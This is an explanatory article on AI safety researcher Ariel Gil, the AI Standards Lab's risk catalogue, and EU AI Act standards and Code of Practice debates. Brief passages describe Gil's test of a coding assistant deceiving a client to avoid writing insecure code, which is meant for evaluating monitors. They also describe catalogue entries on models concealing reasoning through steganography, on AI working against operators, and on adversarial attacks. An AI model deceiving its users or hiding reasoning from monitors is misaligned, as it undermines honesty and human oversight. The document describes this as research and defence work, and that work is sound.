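# Ariel Gil: co-founder of the AI Standards Lab and AI safety researcher

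## Ariel Gil's career from mechatronics to AI safety

Ariel Gil is a mechatronics engineer who moved into AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2023, Gil co-founded the AI Standards Lab, a small non-profit that turns research on AI risks into text for European technical standards and codes. Gil now works as a technical research manager at Pivotal Research, which runs a research fellowship in London. Gil has argued in writing that standards and codes are worth safety researchers' effort. Gil has also warned that AI systems doing safety research may produce flawed results that nobody catches.

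The only account of Gil's life before 2023 is a short biography and list of projects on Gil's personal website, which includes few dates and does not name the university or the engineering employers. Most of the dates from 2023 onward come from funders, forum posts and the training programme that Gil joined.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 2019 | Gil leads a university racing team to 28th place out of 110 |
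| Undated | Jobs in eye-surgery robotics, ultrasound diagnostics and laser eye treatment |
| March 2023 | AI Safety Camp project on AI regulation begins, with Gil on the team |
| 2023 | Gil co-founds the AI Standards Lab |
| October 2024 | Gil and five Lab colleagues publish a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures |
| September 2025 | Gil runs a small experiment on deception by coding assistants |
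| April 2026 | First dated trace of Gil at Pivotal Research |

### Racing cars and medical devices

Mechatronics combines mechanical engineering, electronics and software, and Gil's student work covered most of that range. He led a 35-person team that placed 28th out of 110 in Formula SAE, an international competition in which university teams design, build and race a small single-seat car. The team aimed for the top ten the following year, but the organisers cancelled the event because of COVID-19, so the 28th-place finish dates from about 2019.

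Gil was also responsible for system integration, making the car's separately designed parts work together, and for modelling how the car would handle. Over three years Gil spent more than 300 hours analysing measured tyre data in the numerical programming environment MATLAB, and built models of the car and the racetrack to find where performance could improve. A later "team strategy" project started from the result the team wanted in competition and worked back to the design requirements the car would have to meet.

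The website mentions a capstone thesis on an electric racing car, which suggests that Gil completed an engineering course. Neither the site nor Gil's forum profile gives the degree title, university or year.

Gil then went into medical technology, as an early member of a startup building semi-autonomous robots for eye surgery. By Gil's account, the company raised $50 million and grew to more than 50 employees. Gil later worked on ultrasound diagnostics that used machine learning, and on a laser treatment for eye floaters, the specks and threads that drift across a person's vision. Gil says engineering risk management shaped the later work on AI governance, but doesn't say which job that experience came from. In comments on the discussion forum LessWrong, under the name Ariel_, Gil describes progress in robotics as a succession of bottlenecks: gearboxes at one time, then motor power and processing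 delays, and more recently machine vision and batteries.

### The European rules behind the standards work

Gil entered AI safety through European product regulation. The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024, and legislators amended it in 2026. Makers of certain high-risk AI systems must show that they have taken the required risk management measures before those systems can enter the European market. The Act describes these measures only in general terms.

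The detail goes into harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Following them is optional, but a company that does is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards for the AI Act.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks; large language models are the main example. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, October 2024), a catalogue that Gil co-wrote, explains that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Systemic risk can spread through society and threaten public health, security or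 fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document.

Gipiškis and colleagues point out that in a mature industry, an engineer who wants to know whether a product is safe enough may be able to look up a threshold in an approved standard. Engineers working on the most advanced general-purpose AI have no such threshold to look up. Safety law also commonly requires engineers to take account of the "state of the art", but the Commission defines that phrase by consolidated findings and accepted good practice, so it need not include research that is still experimental, as much AI safety research is. Somebody therefore has to sort through this research and put the usable part into a form that a standards committee can consider. Gil's first team in the field took on this job.

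### The 2023 camp project

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which volunteer teams spend several months on an AI safety project under a research lead. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, presents it in a fundraising appeal, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, as both an incubator for new organisations and a way into the field for newcomers. Many of the fourteen teams formed for the 2023 edition worked on the theory of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) or ran experiments on language models.

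Gil joined "Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI Regulation", whose research lead was Koen Holtman. AI Safety Camp's summary of that year's projects lists six other participants: Jonathan Claybrough, Christopher Denq, Anastasiia Gaidashenko, Rommel Songco, Edward Stevinson and Chin Ze Shen. Collaborators from outside the camp included Anthony Barrett, Siméon Campos and Banu Turkmen.

The team set out to write text that might end up in AI safety standards that governments could enforce. In its summary, the team described the belief that voluntary guidelines will be enough as "still popular in the US and among certain businesses", and said that the EU's approach goes far beyond it. The AI Act was still a draft at the time, and the team expected its ban on non-compliant high-risk systems to apply from 2025 or slightly later.

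Unlike an ordinary policy paper, the project had access to the committee, because Holtman and some of the outside collaborators were active members of JTC 21 and could propose the team's text there. The volunteers rewrote findings from the theoretical and applied academic literature as draft standards text, mostly on risk analysis and risk management for general-purpose AI. They wanted every passage to stay within the legal scope of the Act and also to reduce long-term existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or whole future. They also coordinated with people drafting American guidance around NIST, the US government's standards institute.

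The team planned a second phase that would run until the end of 2023 and be open to new contributors. After a few months of volunteer work, the team reported that the camp had already proved its process could scale, but the summary does not include the number of passages the committee had accepted.

### From volunteer team to AI Standards Lab

The second phase turned into an organisation, the AI Standards Lab. In a recruitment notice for early 2024, the Lab traced its origin to a pilot that Holtman led at AI Safety Camp in March 2023. Gil dates the co-founding to 2023. At the time of the notice, the Lab was looking for two or three full-time research analysts to speed up the writing of standards in JTC 21, for 8 to 12 months at $25 to $35 an hour. Applicants did not have to live in the EU. The Lab was still securing the money to expand.

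It is less clear who founded the Lab with Gil. Gil's biography uses the word "co-founded" but mentions no partner, and Ellen counts "2+ founders" of the Lab among the camp's alumni without naming them. Holtman, who led the pilot, is the most likely other founder, but the recruitment notice doesn't use that word. Holtman also kept a separate business, Holtman Systems Research, and is listed under both organisations on the 2024 catalogue. Three of the six authors of that catalogue, the Lab's largest early publication, had worked together on the camp's volunteer team: Gil, Holtman and Chin.

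In January 2025 Gil wrote a testimonial for the camp, which Ellen used in the appeal for donations. Gil guessed that without the camp, full-time employment in the field would have come at least a year later, and added that the EU standards, then "close to completion", would have been "a lot weaker". Gil is well placed to judge the effect on Gil's own career. The claim about the standards is harder to credit without a comparison of the standards with and without the Lab's text, because Gil is an interested party. The standards were also further from completion than Gil thought. The Commission was still stressing the urgency of timely delivery at a CEN-CENELEC meeting reported in the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (June 2025). By then CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, most of them adopted from the international bodies ISO and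 IEC.

### Money and legal form

The same appeal lists four grants, totaling $594,000, that grew out of Holtman's camp project: $10,000 from a funder abbreviated "NL", $184,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from Open Philanthropy and $200,000 from a fund abbreviated "AISTOF". Ellen puts the total for all projects that started at the camp at $1.4 million, so this project received more than two fifths of the money. Open Philanthropy's notice, *AI Standards Lab AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks*, confirms its $200,000 grant and names the Lab as the recipient.

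Gil's website gives a much higher figure for the Lab's funding, more than $1 million. A later grant round accounts for most of the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended $328,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn for the Lab and Holtman Systems Research together. With the earlier grants, the total is $922,000.

Gil's figure is plausible, though the published grants fall at least $78,000 short of it. Donors who appear on neither list may have given the rest. The 2025 recommendation includes a $100,000 pledge that Tallinn would pay only to match donations from elsewhere. If the Lab raised $100,000 to claim the pledge in full, the total would pass $1 million. But the announcement gives no matching rate for the Lab and does not record whether the donations arrived, and part of the $328,000 may have gone to Holtman's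 business.

The Lab's legal status is also unclear. Gil calls it a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund names a different charity, Players Philanthropy Fund, as the recipient of the 2025 money on behalf of the Lab and Holtman Systems Research. Both descriptions would fit if the Lab works under a larger sponsor's tax status, as small non-profits often do. The Lab could also have its own charitable status and have used an intermediary because the grant was a joint one.

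### The move to technical research and Pivotal

Gil was still calling the Lab "my current work" in January 2025. Gil later stepped back to a role described on the website as advisory or board, to concentrate on technical research. The stated focus is AI control (how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted) and the ways automated alignment could fail. Automated alignment means using AI systems to do the research needed to make more capable AI systems safe.

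In September 2025, as an early part of this work, Gil built a three-turn test conversation in which a client asks a coding assistant for insecure code. Gil wanted to see whether the assistant would deceive the client, for the client's own good, to avoid writing it. The conversation was meant as a somewhat realistic setting for trying out monitors, the tools that watch an AI system for such behaviour, though Gil called it a toy environment. A second project, on whether people can spot subtle errors in safety research done by AI, produced a governance paper and a research agenda before Gil paused it.

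Gil kept some ties to policy after moving away from it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a University of Oxford paper, lists Gil among its 29 authors, along with Holtman and two others from the Lab's catalogue. In an undated LessWrong comment, Ariel_ admits to not having kept up much with policy debates for some months, but offers to pass concrete suggestions on to contacts in EU policy.

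Gil's present employer, Pivotal Research, was originally called the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative. Gil's start date there is not public. The earliest dated trace of Gil at Pivotal is a recruitment post from April 20, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026), which lists "Ariel" last of the four names in its byline. The fellowship brought around 25 people to London for nine weeks, each to work on a project with a mentor from another organisation, such as Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute.

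Pivotal's research managers, whose job differs from that of the mentors, meet fellows every week to help with project scope, obstacles and career plans, according to Häberli and colleagues. Gil has described a group session in which fellows argued for and against a series of statements. About two thirds of the fellows doubted that current methods were on track to align or control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

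Gil's website and forum profile both list the research manager post as current, but neither is dated. The fellowship is growing. In a newer announcement, tobias h advertises 15 weeks of funded, full-time research in London, starting on January 18, 2027.

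## How the AI Standards Lab turns safety research into text for standards

Standards committees need short, neutral passages that use fixed terms and make sense on their own, so that engineers at different companies will read them the same way. AI safety research papers instead set out a method, report experiments and argue for a conclusion. Few safety researchers write in the style committees need, and most of those who do have no way to submit their text.

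Only people inside JTC 21 can propose text to it. National standards bodies appoint the technical experts who write its drafts, and joining a national committee typically requires a fee, as Pouget, Holtman and Emborg explain in *Standard Setting* (2022), an online guide that Holtman and Emborg updated in 2025. CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts, and confidentiality rules bar them from revealing working drafts, so outside researchers can't see the text their contributions would have to fit.

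### From the literature to the committee

The AI Standards Lab's work starts with a survey of existing research. According to its recruitment notice for early 2024, it also planned to turn the relevant parts of a long risk management profile for general-purpose AI into contributions for JTC 21. The profile came from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley.

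The Lab's analysts go through this material and extract risk sources, the harms they can lead to, and risk management measures. A single paper may supply several of these. For example, the Lab took both a risk source and a measure from one study of steganography (hiding a message inside ordinary text). The risk source is that a model may conceal its reasoning in innocent-looking words, and the measure is to paraphrase the text, which can remove some of the hidden content.

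The analysts then rewrite each entry in standards language with the help of a style guide. Standards writers use "shall" only for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permission and "can" for possibility. JTC 21's drafters follow this convention. In the May 2026 draft of their risk management standard, sold through iTeh Standards as *AI Risk Management*, they used the AI Act's definition of an AI system but replaced "may" with "can".

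Finally, a committee member such as Holtman submits the text. According to Pouget and colleagues, a draft leaves its working group only if the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus. National bodies then comment on it and later vote. A working group may drop very controversial material to get a draft through.

### The risk catalogue inside JTC 21

JTC 21 had planned early on to include this kind of text. *AI Risk Management*, a notice of the proposed standard from the British standards body BSI, dates from before the AI Act became law and includes "check lists for AI risk management". The lists would accompany binding requirements modelled on Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, and would give an informational, non-exhaustive overview of AI-specific risk sources, harms and countermeasures.

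By May 2024 the lists had become an annex provisionally titled "Risk Catalogue", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The working group was filling the annex partly from PLOT4ai, a library of AI threats by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá, and expected to borrow from international standards on medical device risks.

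Holtman wrote a style guide to help newcomers contribute to this annex. The committee's experts could share it freely with outsiders, who could then write or review text together and submit it through an expert. This avoided much of the confidentiality problem, because outsiders could learn the required form without seeing the draft. The Lab's "internal style guide" is probably the same document or an earlier version, since Holtman led the Lab's pilot project.

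### The October 2024 catalogue

The Lab's own catalogue, by Gipiškis, Gil and four colleagues, is the fullest public example of what this process produces. It has more than 200 references and sorts its entries into risk sources and risk management measures. They took their core definitions from the AI Act and international standards where they could. In one example, they use an attack on a self-driving car to show how the terms relate to each other.

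| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | An element that, alone or combined with others, can give rise to risk | A sticker on a stop sign makes the car's AI read it as a signal to accelerate |
| Harm | A negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property and the environment | The car hits a pedestrian |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How likely such a crash is, and how bad it would be |
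| Risk management measure | A step designed to lower risk, alone or together with other steps | Training the AI on doctored images, with the right answers supplied |

The catalogue lists some weaknesses of measures as separate risk sources. For example, the training in the last row, known as adversarial training, can go on too long and make the model less robust on images it has not seen. Another entry covers robustness certificates, which guarantee that a model will withstand attacks up to a certain strength. An attacker who knows that limit can use an attack slightly stronger than it.

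The definition of a measure is loose, since a step "designed" to lower risk may not succeed. On a poster about the catalogue, which Gil hosts, Gipiškis and colleagues defined a measure more strictly, as something that reduces risk when applied in its proper context. The looser definition suits a collection that includes much unproven research.

The entries start with a model's training data and continue through fine-tuning, evaluation, release and monitoring in use. Separate chapters cover attacks on models, cybersecurity, and AI systems that pursue goals, deceive people or copy themselves to other machines. The last chapter covers effects on the world, including disinformation, financial instability, weapons, discrimination, loss of privacy and energy use.

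The best-known comparable work is the AI Risk Repository, a directory that classifies AI risks by cause and by subject area. Its "risks" correspond roughly to the Lab's risk sources. The Lab also provides the measures and a licence that lets standards writers paste its text into a draft. The repository better suits readers who want a worked-out classification, because the Lab's categories overlap and are only meant to help readers find entries.

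### The "experimental" label

Gipiškis and colleagues label a measure "experimental" when its inventors say that its drawbacks are poorly understood or that it is still at the research stage. Examples are debate, in which two AI models argue over an answer so that a human can judge it more easily, and protocols for monitoring an AI system that may be working against its operators. Benchmarking, red teaming (simulated attacks to find a model's weaknesses) and limits on a system's access rights do not have this label.

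The label matters because the legal "state of the art" need not include experimental research. Risk sources never carry the label. Gipiškis and colleagues hold that knowledge of every listed risk source is part of the state of the art, even when the countermeasure is not. If regulators agreed, a company could hardly claim ignorance of a listed risk source, though it might not have to use an experimental countermeasure.

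That is a generous reading of "consolidated findings", the phrase in the Commission's definition. The entry on hidden reasoning cites only one paper and describes the tendency only as one that "might naturally emerge". The measures are also labelled inconsistently. The paraphrasing remedy is based on that same paper but has no "experimental" label. A standards writer would need to check the evidence behind an entry before relying on its label.

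### The engineering loop and the free licence

The catalogue is meant for use in an iterative process common in safety engineering. Engineers start with a trained model, identify risk sources, estimate the risks, apply measures and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the model or add measures and repeat these steps. The process continues after release because new uses and failures emerge.

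The list of risk sources helps at the identification stage, where the main danger is overlooking a risk. Safety engineers assume that people make mistakes, so they rely on checklists as well as experienced specialists. The measures help later in the loop, when the team chooses how to respond.

Gipiškis and colleagues put the catalogue and the chapter explaining the loop in the public domain, so anyone may copy or change the text without giving credit. They also avoided copying significant passages from their sources, so that no third party would hold rights in the wording. This removes a practical obstacle, because CEN and CENELEC's members reserve the rights to their standards and usually sell them. But a committee could use the Lab's text without leaving a public record of its source.

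### Why the entries give no instructions

Each entry has a type, a title and a description in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook. The description explains what a measure is, but not whether or when a company should use it. Gipiškis and colleagues wanted to keep those two discussions separate and to stay neutral between regulatory systems, so that an American or British body could use the same text as JTC 21.

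This approach probably also helps committees that work by consensus, because experts who disagree about whether every developer should pay for outside red teaming may still agree on what red teaming is.

The style is inconsistent in places. An entry on backup systems states that an aircraft whose landing gear relies on AI "must" have a mechanical or hydraulic alternative, which is an instruction. Another describes how one developer's unrestricted release can undo its competitors' precautions, which is a risk, but the entry is listed as a risk management measure. These errors are easy to fix, but they matter because the text is meant to be copied directly.

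Regulators and standards writers still have to decide which companies must apply a measure, how thoroughly, and how much risk may remain afterwards. These harder questions are left out deliberately. Gipiškis and colleagues say that judging acceptable risk is arguably the most difficult step in the loop, because it mixes technical and moral questions. They argue that, under the AI Act, a company's engineers or managers should find out what society as a whole accepts rather than answer the moral part alone.

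The catalogue doesn't rank its entries. A model's sensitivity to spacing in a prompt gets much the same treatment as an attack on critical infrastructure, and the reader has to work out which matters more in a given case. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that neither the list nor anything derived from it is exhaustive. They mostly left out measures that existing international standards already cover, so a company that used only the catalogue would miss some well-established precautions. For small firms whose models pose no systemic risk, the burden of some measures may outweigh their benefit.

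Coverage is thinnest in evaluation. On their poster, Gipiškis and colleagues reported a general lack of measures for the risk sources that arise when developers test general-purpose models. A developer could therefore complete every available test and wrongly conclude that the risk was under control.

### One finding on its way to becoming a requirement

Two entries on interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their outputs, show how much work remains after the Lab has finished. Engineers sometimes check an image-recognition model with a heatmap of the parts of a picture that supposedly drove its decision. If the heatmap for a photograph of a dog highlights the dog's outline, the model seems to have used the right part of the picture.

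The risk source is that people misunderstand or overestimate such results. In support, the catalogue cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), which found that some techniques highlight the edges of objects regardless of the underlying model. The heatmap of the dog could therefore look convincing even if the model had learned nothing about dogs, and viewers who already expect the model to work may take it as confirmation.

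The matching measure comes from the same paper. An engineer replaces the model's learned parameters with random values and produces the heatmap again, or produces one from a model trained on scrambled data. If the heatmap barely changes, it did not depend on what the model had learned, and the engineer should not trust the technique.

The entry currently says only that engineers can use these tests. A committee that wanted to make them compulsory might write that a provider relying on heatmaps as evidence that a risk is under control shall repeat them with randomised parameters, and shall not rely on the technique if the two sets are too similar. Nearly everything in that requirement apart from the test itself would be new. The committee would have to define "too similar", choose a way to measure it, and decide what records to keep and whether to repeat the test after each update.

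Pouget and colleagues consider the field too diverse for many numerical thresholds, so the committee is unlikely to set a fixed number for "too similar". It would more likely tell each provider to set and justify its own limit, which could be lenient.

Passing the test would not prove that the heatmaps were accurate either. Another entry in the catalogue describes how an attacker can add invisible noise to an image that changes the explanation to whatever the attacker wants without changing the model's answer. A sensible requirement would therefore use the test to rule out bad techniques, and call for other evidence before a good-looking result is accepted.

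### The checklists in 2025 and 2026

JTC 21 finished its draft risk management standard in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft went out to national bodies for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards lists March 30, 2027 as the publication date.

In the 71-page draft, the nearest equivalent to the "Risk Catalogue" annex is an annex of about five pages that gives examples of hazards and the situations and harms they can lead to. It has a different title, which no longer mentions countermeasures. The draft also uses "hazard" where the Lab wrote "risk source". Gipiškis and colleagues had said they had no strong opinion on which term to use.

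The longer checklist may have moved to a separate JTC 21 technical report, "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management". A 2026 overview on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the report as under development and not yet numbered. Its title closely matches the original proposal, so the committee seems to have split the plan in two. Neither document would require a company to use any particular measure from a checklist, because the annex is informative and technical reports do not set requirements.

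The main text of the draft also does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, a question the Lab had left to regulators. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk.

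## Can standards and codes make advanced AI safer? Gil's view and its critics

Gil thinks writing standards and codes is worth safety researchers' effort, even though a standard that lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk does not guarantee a safe product. Gil has made the case for this work mostly in short forum comments, so some steps of the argument have to come from the Lab and its collaborators.

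### Why the wording matters

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the risk that remains in a high-risk system to be "acceptable". Pouget and colleagues say a standard could specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, which experts should make that judgement, and when a company should consult outsiders. Companies that want the legal protection of a harmonised standard will have to follow its text.

In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it checks draft standards against the law but may not interfere in their technical substance. It can write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short, but had no plans to do so. The substance therefore depends on the unpaid experts who contribute draft text. The few full-time analysts the AI Standards Lab wanted to hire in 2024 could supply much of that text.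 The Lab also invited safety researchers to get in touch if they wanted their results in enforceable standards.

Gil's engineering experience supports the same conclusion. Writing on LessWrong as Ariel_, Gil said that when a team develops something new, such as a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out the requirements. The team has to decide which surgical tools the robot will hold and how far it must move, and if those decisions are wrong, "the best design will still be wrong". Gil was not discussing standards there, but a safety standard is also a set of requirements, and mistakes in it would affect every company that follows it.

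### The example of surgical robots

A reader of the forum post *Seeking Paid Case Studies on Standards* pointed out that nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. The reader asked whether any other industry had written standards while it was that confused about safety.

Gil gave medical robotics as an example. No company had brought a fully autonomous surgical robot to market, and Gil said that firms often wait for another company to release the first product of a new kind and then copy its approach. Medical standards barely covered machine learning, so a company that wanted to use it had to make its own safety argument to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many companies avoided that risk by building robots that a surgeon controls or by using older algorithms instead of deep learning.

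In this example, better standards might have let the companies use machine learning safely. But the lack of standards also made the companies more cautious, because the FDA could keep their products off the market. The EU does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so gaps in its rules leave them freer. This suggests that a regulator's power to refuse a product matters at least as much as the text of the standard.

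Gil accepts that caution can cause delays. In another comment, Gil compared AI with medical trials, where ethical rules delay some patients' treatment by years, and with gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous and which society chooses to restrain.

### Gil on the Code of Practice

Gil's most detailed remarks on the Code, from spring 2025, concern its third draft. They appear under *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a LessWrong post that urged safety researchers to respond to an EU consultation open until May 22.

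Opinions among Gil's colleagues varied, but "we are generally happy", Gil wrote. The draft's selected systemic risks included loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gil rejected the suggestion that the EU was neglecting AI safety and thought the opposite would be easier to argue, because many safety organisations had supported the Code and almost all its chairs and vice-chairs were respected governance researchers.

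A few months earlier, in his testimonial for AI Safety Camp, Gil had described the Lab's kind of work as highly neglected. Both statements can be true if many people in Brussels shared the concern but few were drafting standards text about it, which was roughly the Lab's reason for hiring. The case for sending more safety researchers to work on the Code itself is weaker, because the field was already well represented there.

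The post's author was disappointed that the draft did not mention interpretability. Gil replied that the Code was meant to specify outcomes, and that interpretability techniques "arent good enough yet" to be mandatory for reducing systemic risk. The author then quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also thought it was too early for a mandate but wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. A disclosure rule would avoid Gil's objection because it wouldn't force anyone to rely on an immature technique.

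Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) liked the third draft much less, calling it "faulty" in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* in late March. The draft put risks to fundamental rights in a second list, Appendix 1.2, which providers only had to consider. Gil conceded that colleagues had valid concerns about how that appendix fitted the Act, and suggested moving parts of it into the main list. But Gil approved of the draft overall because the main list already included catastrophic risks.

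How much the Code can achieve also depends on the legal powers behind it. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The FDA has much more control, because a medical company has to persuade it before selling a product, while the Commission has to find a problem and then act on it.

### How much the Lab contributed

Gil calls the Lab "a key contributor to the final GPAI Code of Practice" but does not say which passages it wrote or influenced. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues count close to 1,000 stakeholders in the drafting. Gil's comment from spring 2025 was more modest, placing the Lab among "many" safety organisations that supported the Code. Neither the Commission nor the chairs appear to have publicly confirmed that the Lab was a key contributor. With so many participants, they may not have credited small contributors individually,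 so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against Gil's claim.

The evidence is better for JTC 21. ETUC, a trade union body with no obvious reason to flatter the Lab, credits Holtman for the committee's style guide. So at least one person from the Lab influenced how outsiders wrote for the committee. But the annex that the guide was written for later shrank, and the guide doesn't support Gil's larger claim that the standards would have been "a lot weaker" without the Lab.

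Confidentiality makes that claim hard to check. According to the European Commission, the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Under a code of conduct, participants also may not reveal who contributed information, except in the official minutes or with that person's consent. A committee member who remembered the Lab's text making a difference might therefore not be free to say so.

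The Lab may be able to get partly around this by publishing what it submitted, since contributors can keep using their own material as long as doing so does not harm the use of the finished standard. Anyone could then compare the submission with the final text, as they already can with the public-domain catalogue of 2024. Matching passages would establish that the Lab had influence, but not that the standard would have been weaker otherwise, since another expert might have proposed much the same thing.

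### Does industry write its own rules?

Safety researchers can improve a standard only if the other people drafting it agree to the changes. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that providers increasingly set the standards used to measure their own systems. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, similarly complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21 in July 2025, saying that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes.

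In its defence, the Commission cited a survey, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. An association for small businesses leads the working group that drafts the risk management standard. The EU also funds some of the weaker participants, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to a consumer organisation and €366,000 a year to ETUC for their work on all kinds of standards.

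Headcounts are a poor measure of influence, though. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts, mostly about the international bodies. One said that well-paid Big Tech representatives spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. Some described companies placing experts on several national committees, which can increase a company's influence where each country has one vote.

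These findings can support both Gil and the critics. If time and drafting skill decide what goes into a standard, a funded team that knows the procedure can offset some of industry's advantage, but volunteers who come and go will achieve little. The interviewees also said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the traditional standards bodies, so a safety researcher in JTC 21 may be arguing mainly with older technology companies.

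The absent developers are working on standards elsewhere. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI announces that it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications for turning international standards into practical assessments. The foundation could make vague standards usable, but it could also let developers help design their own tests.

The European Ombudsman decided the complaint on November 25, 2026. Its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful. That review has had some effect, since the Commission rejected an existing international standard for AI management systems as a basis for the Act's quality management rules, partly because the standard used "risk" in a different sense. The Ombudsman still encouraged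 the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Publishing each expert's affiliation alongside the changes they proposed would do most to settle the argument about industry control, but the present rules prevent it.

### Can anyone standardise a moving target?

Roberts and Ziosi found a second problem that adding more safety researchers would not easily fix. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop and requires a consensus among experts that may not exist for a new technology. Wider participation can slow the process further, because newcomers reopen questions the group had nearly settled. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should keep to well-established problems and general procedures, and leave cutting-edge testing methods to faster organisations such as government AI safety institutes and industry consortia.

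Their case study was fairness in large language models, where disputes about values add to the delay, so the result may not fully apply to problems such as protecting a model's weights from theft. But European standards for high-risk systems have also been slow. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC published the first one almost three and a half years later.

On interpretability, Gil already concedes part of this argument. A standard can require a company to look for dangerous capabilities and justify its safeguards without naming a test that may be obsolete in a year. But a general requirement leaves the company more room to choose an easy test. Handing the details to an industry consortium solves the speed problem but brings back the worry about companies assessing their own work. Government institutes seem better partners in that respect, though Roberts and Ziosi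 found that the institutes' links with the standards bodies were weak.

### Will companies take any notice?

One commenter on the same 2025 LessWrong post argued that even well-written European rules would change little, because the leading developers are based outside the EU and could leave its market or withhold their newest models. In the commenter's view, if alignment proved hard, a dangerous system built elsewhere would still harm Europeans, and if it proved easy, Europe would miss the benefits.

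The post's author replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already expressed willingness to sign the Code. Gil said more cautiously that no company had publicly announced an intention to sign. But Gil thought signing was reasonable for them because most of the draft, apart from the copyright section, matched their existing safety policies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final Code in the summer of 2025, while Meta refused. That counts against the prediction that strict rules would drive the leading companies out. But if Gil was right about the overlap, signing was easy for them and may have changed little. The main gain would be oversight, since a company can quietly weaken its own policy but could face questions from a regulator if it dropped a commitment under the Code.

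### The law in late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, partly because the standards were late. The amendment postponed the main date for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, sets out the revised timetable.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
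| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, without fines for their providers |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The last date covers much of Gil's old field. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk product component.

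The delay is awkward for anyone who trusts standards to make AI safer. Legislators left the detail to a committee, the committee missed its deadlines of April and August 2025, and the legal duties were then postponed. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development.

None of these standards was written for general-purpose models either, although the Lab had said in early 2024 that its contributions to JTC 21 would focus on frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points providers to the Code instead. The Code therefore matters more than the standards for the systems that worry Gil most, but the European Parliament notes that it does not give the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The Lab's part in the Code is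 also harder to document than its part in the standards.

The Code was to be enforced gradually. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos said that regulators could not expect companies to change their practices overnight. Campos, who had collaborated with Gil's camp team in 2023, expected a significant effect by mid-2026. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

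Evidence that the Code works could come from a company that delayed a release, or added a safeguard its own policy didn't require, because of an exchange with the regulator. Signatures and published safety policies won't show whether it works. Comparing the signatories' practices with Meta's before and after 2025 would also help, though Meta differs from them in other ways. The hardest test of the Commission's powers would be a model that the Commission considers dangerous but the developer wants to keep selling.

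## Can AI be trusted to do alignment research? Gil's warning and the evidence

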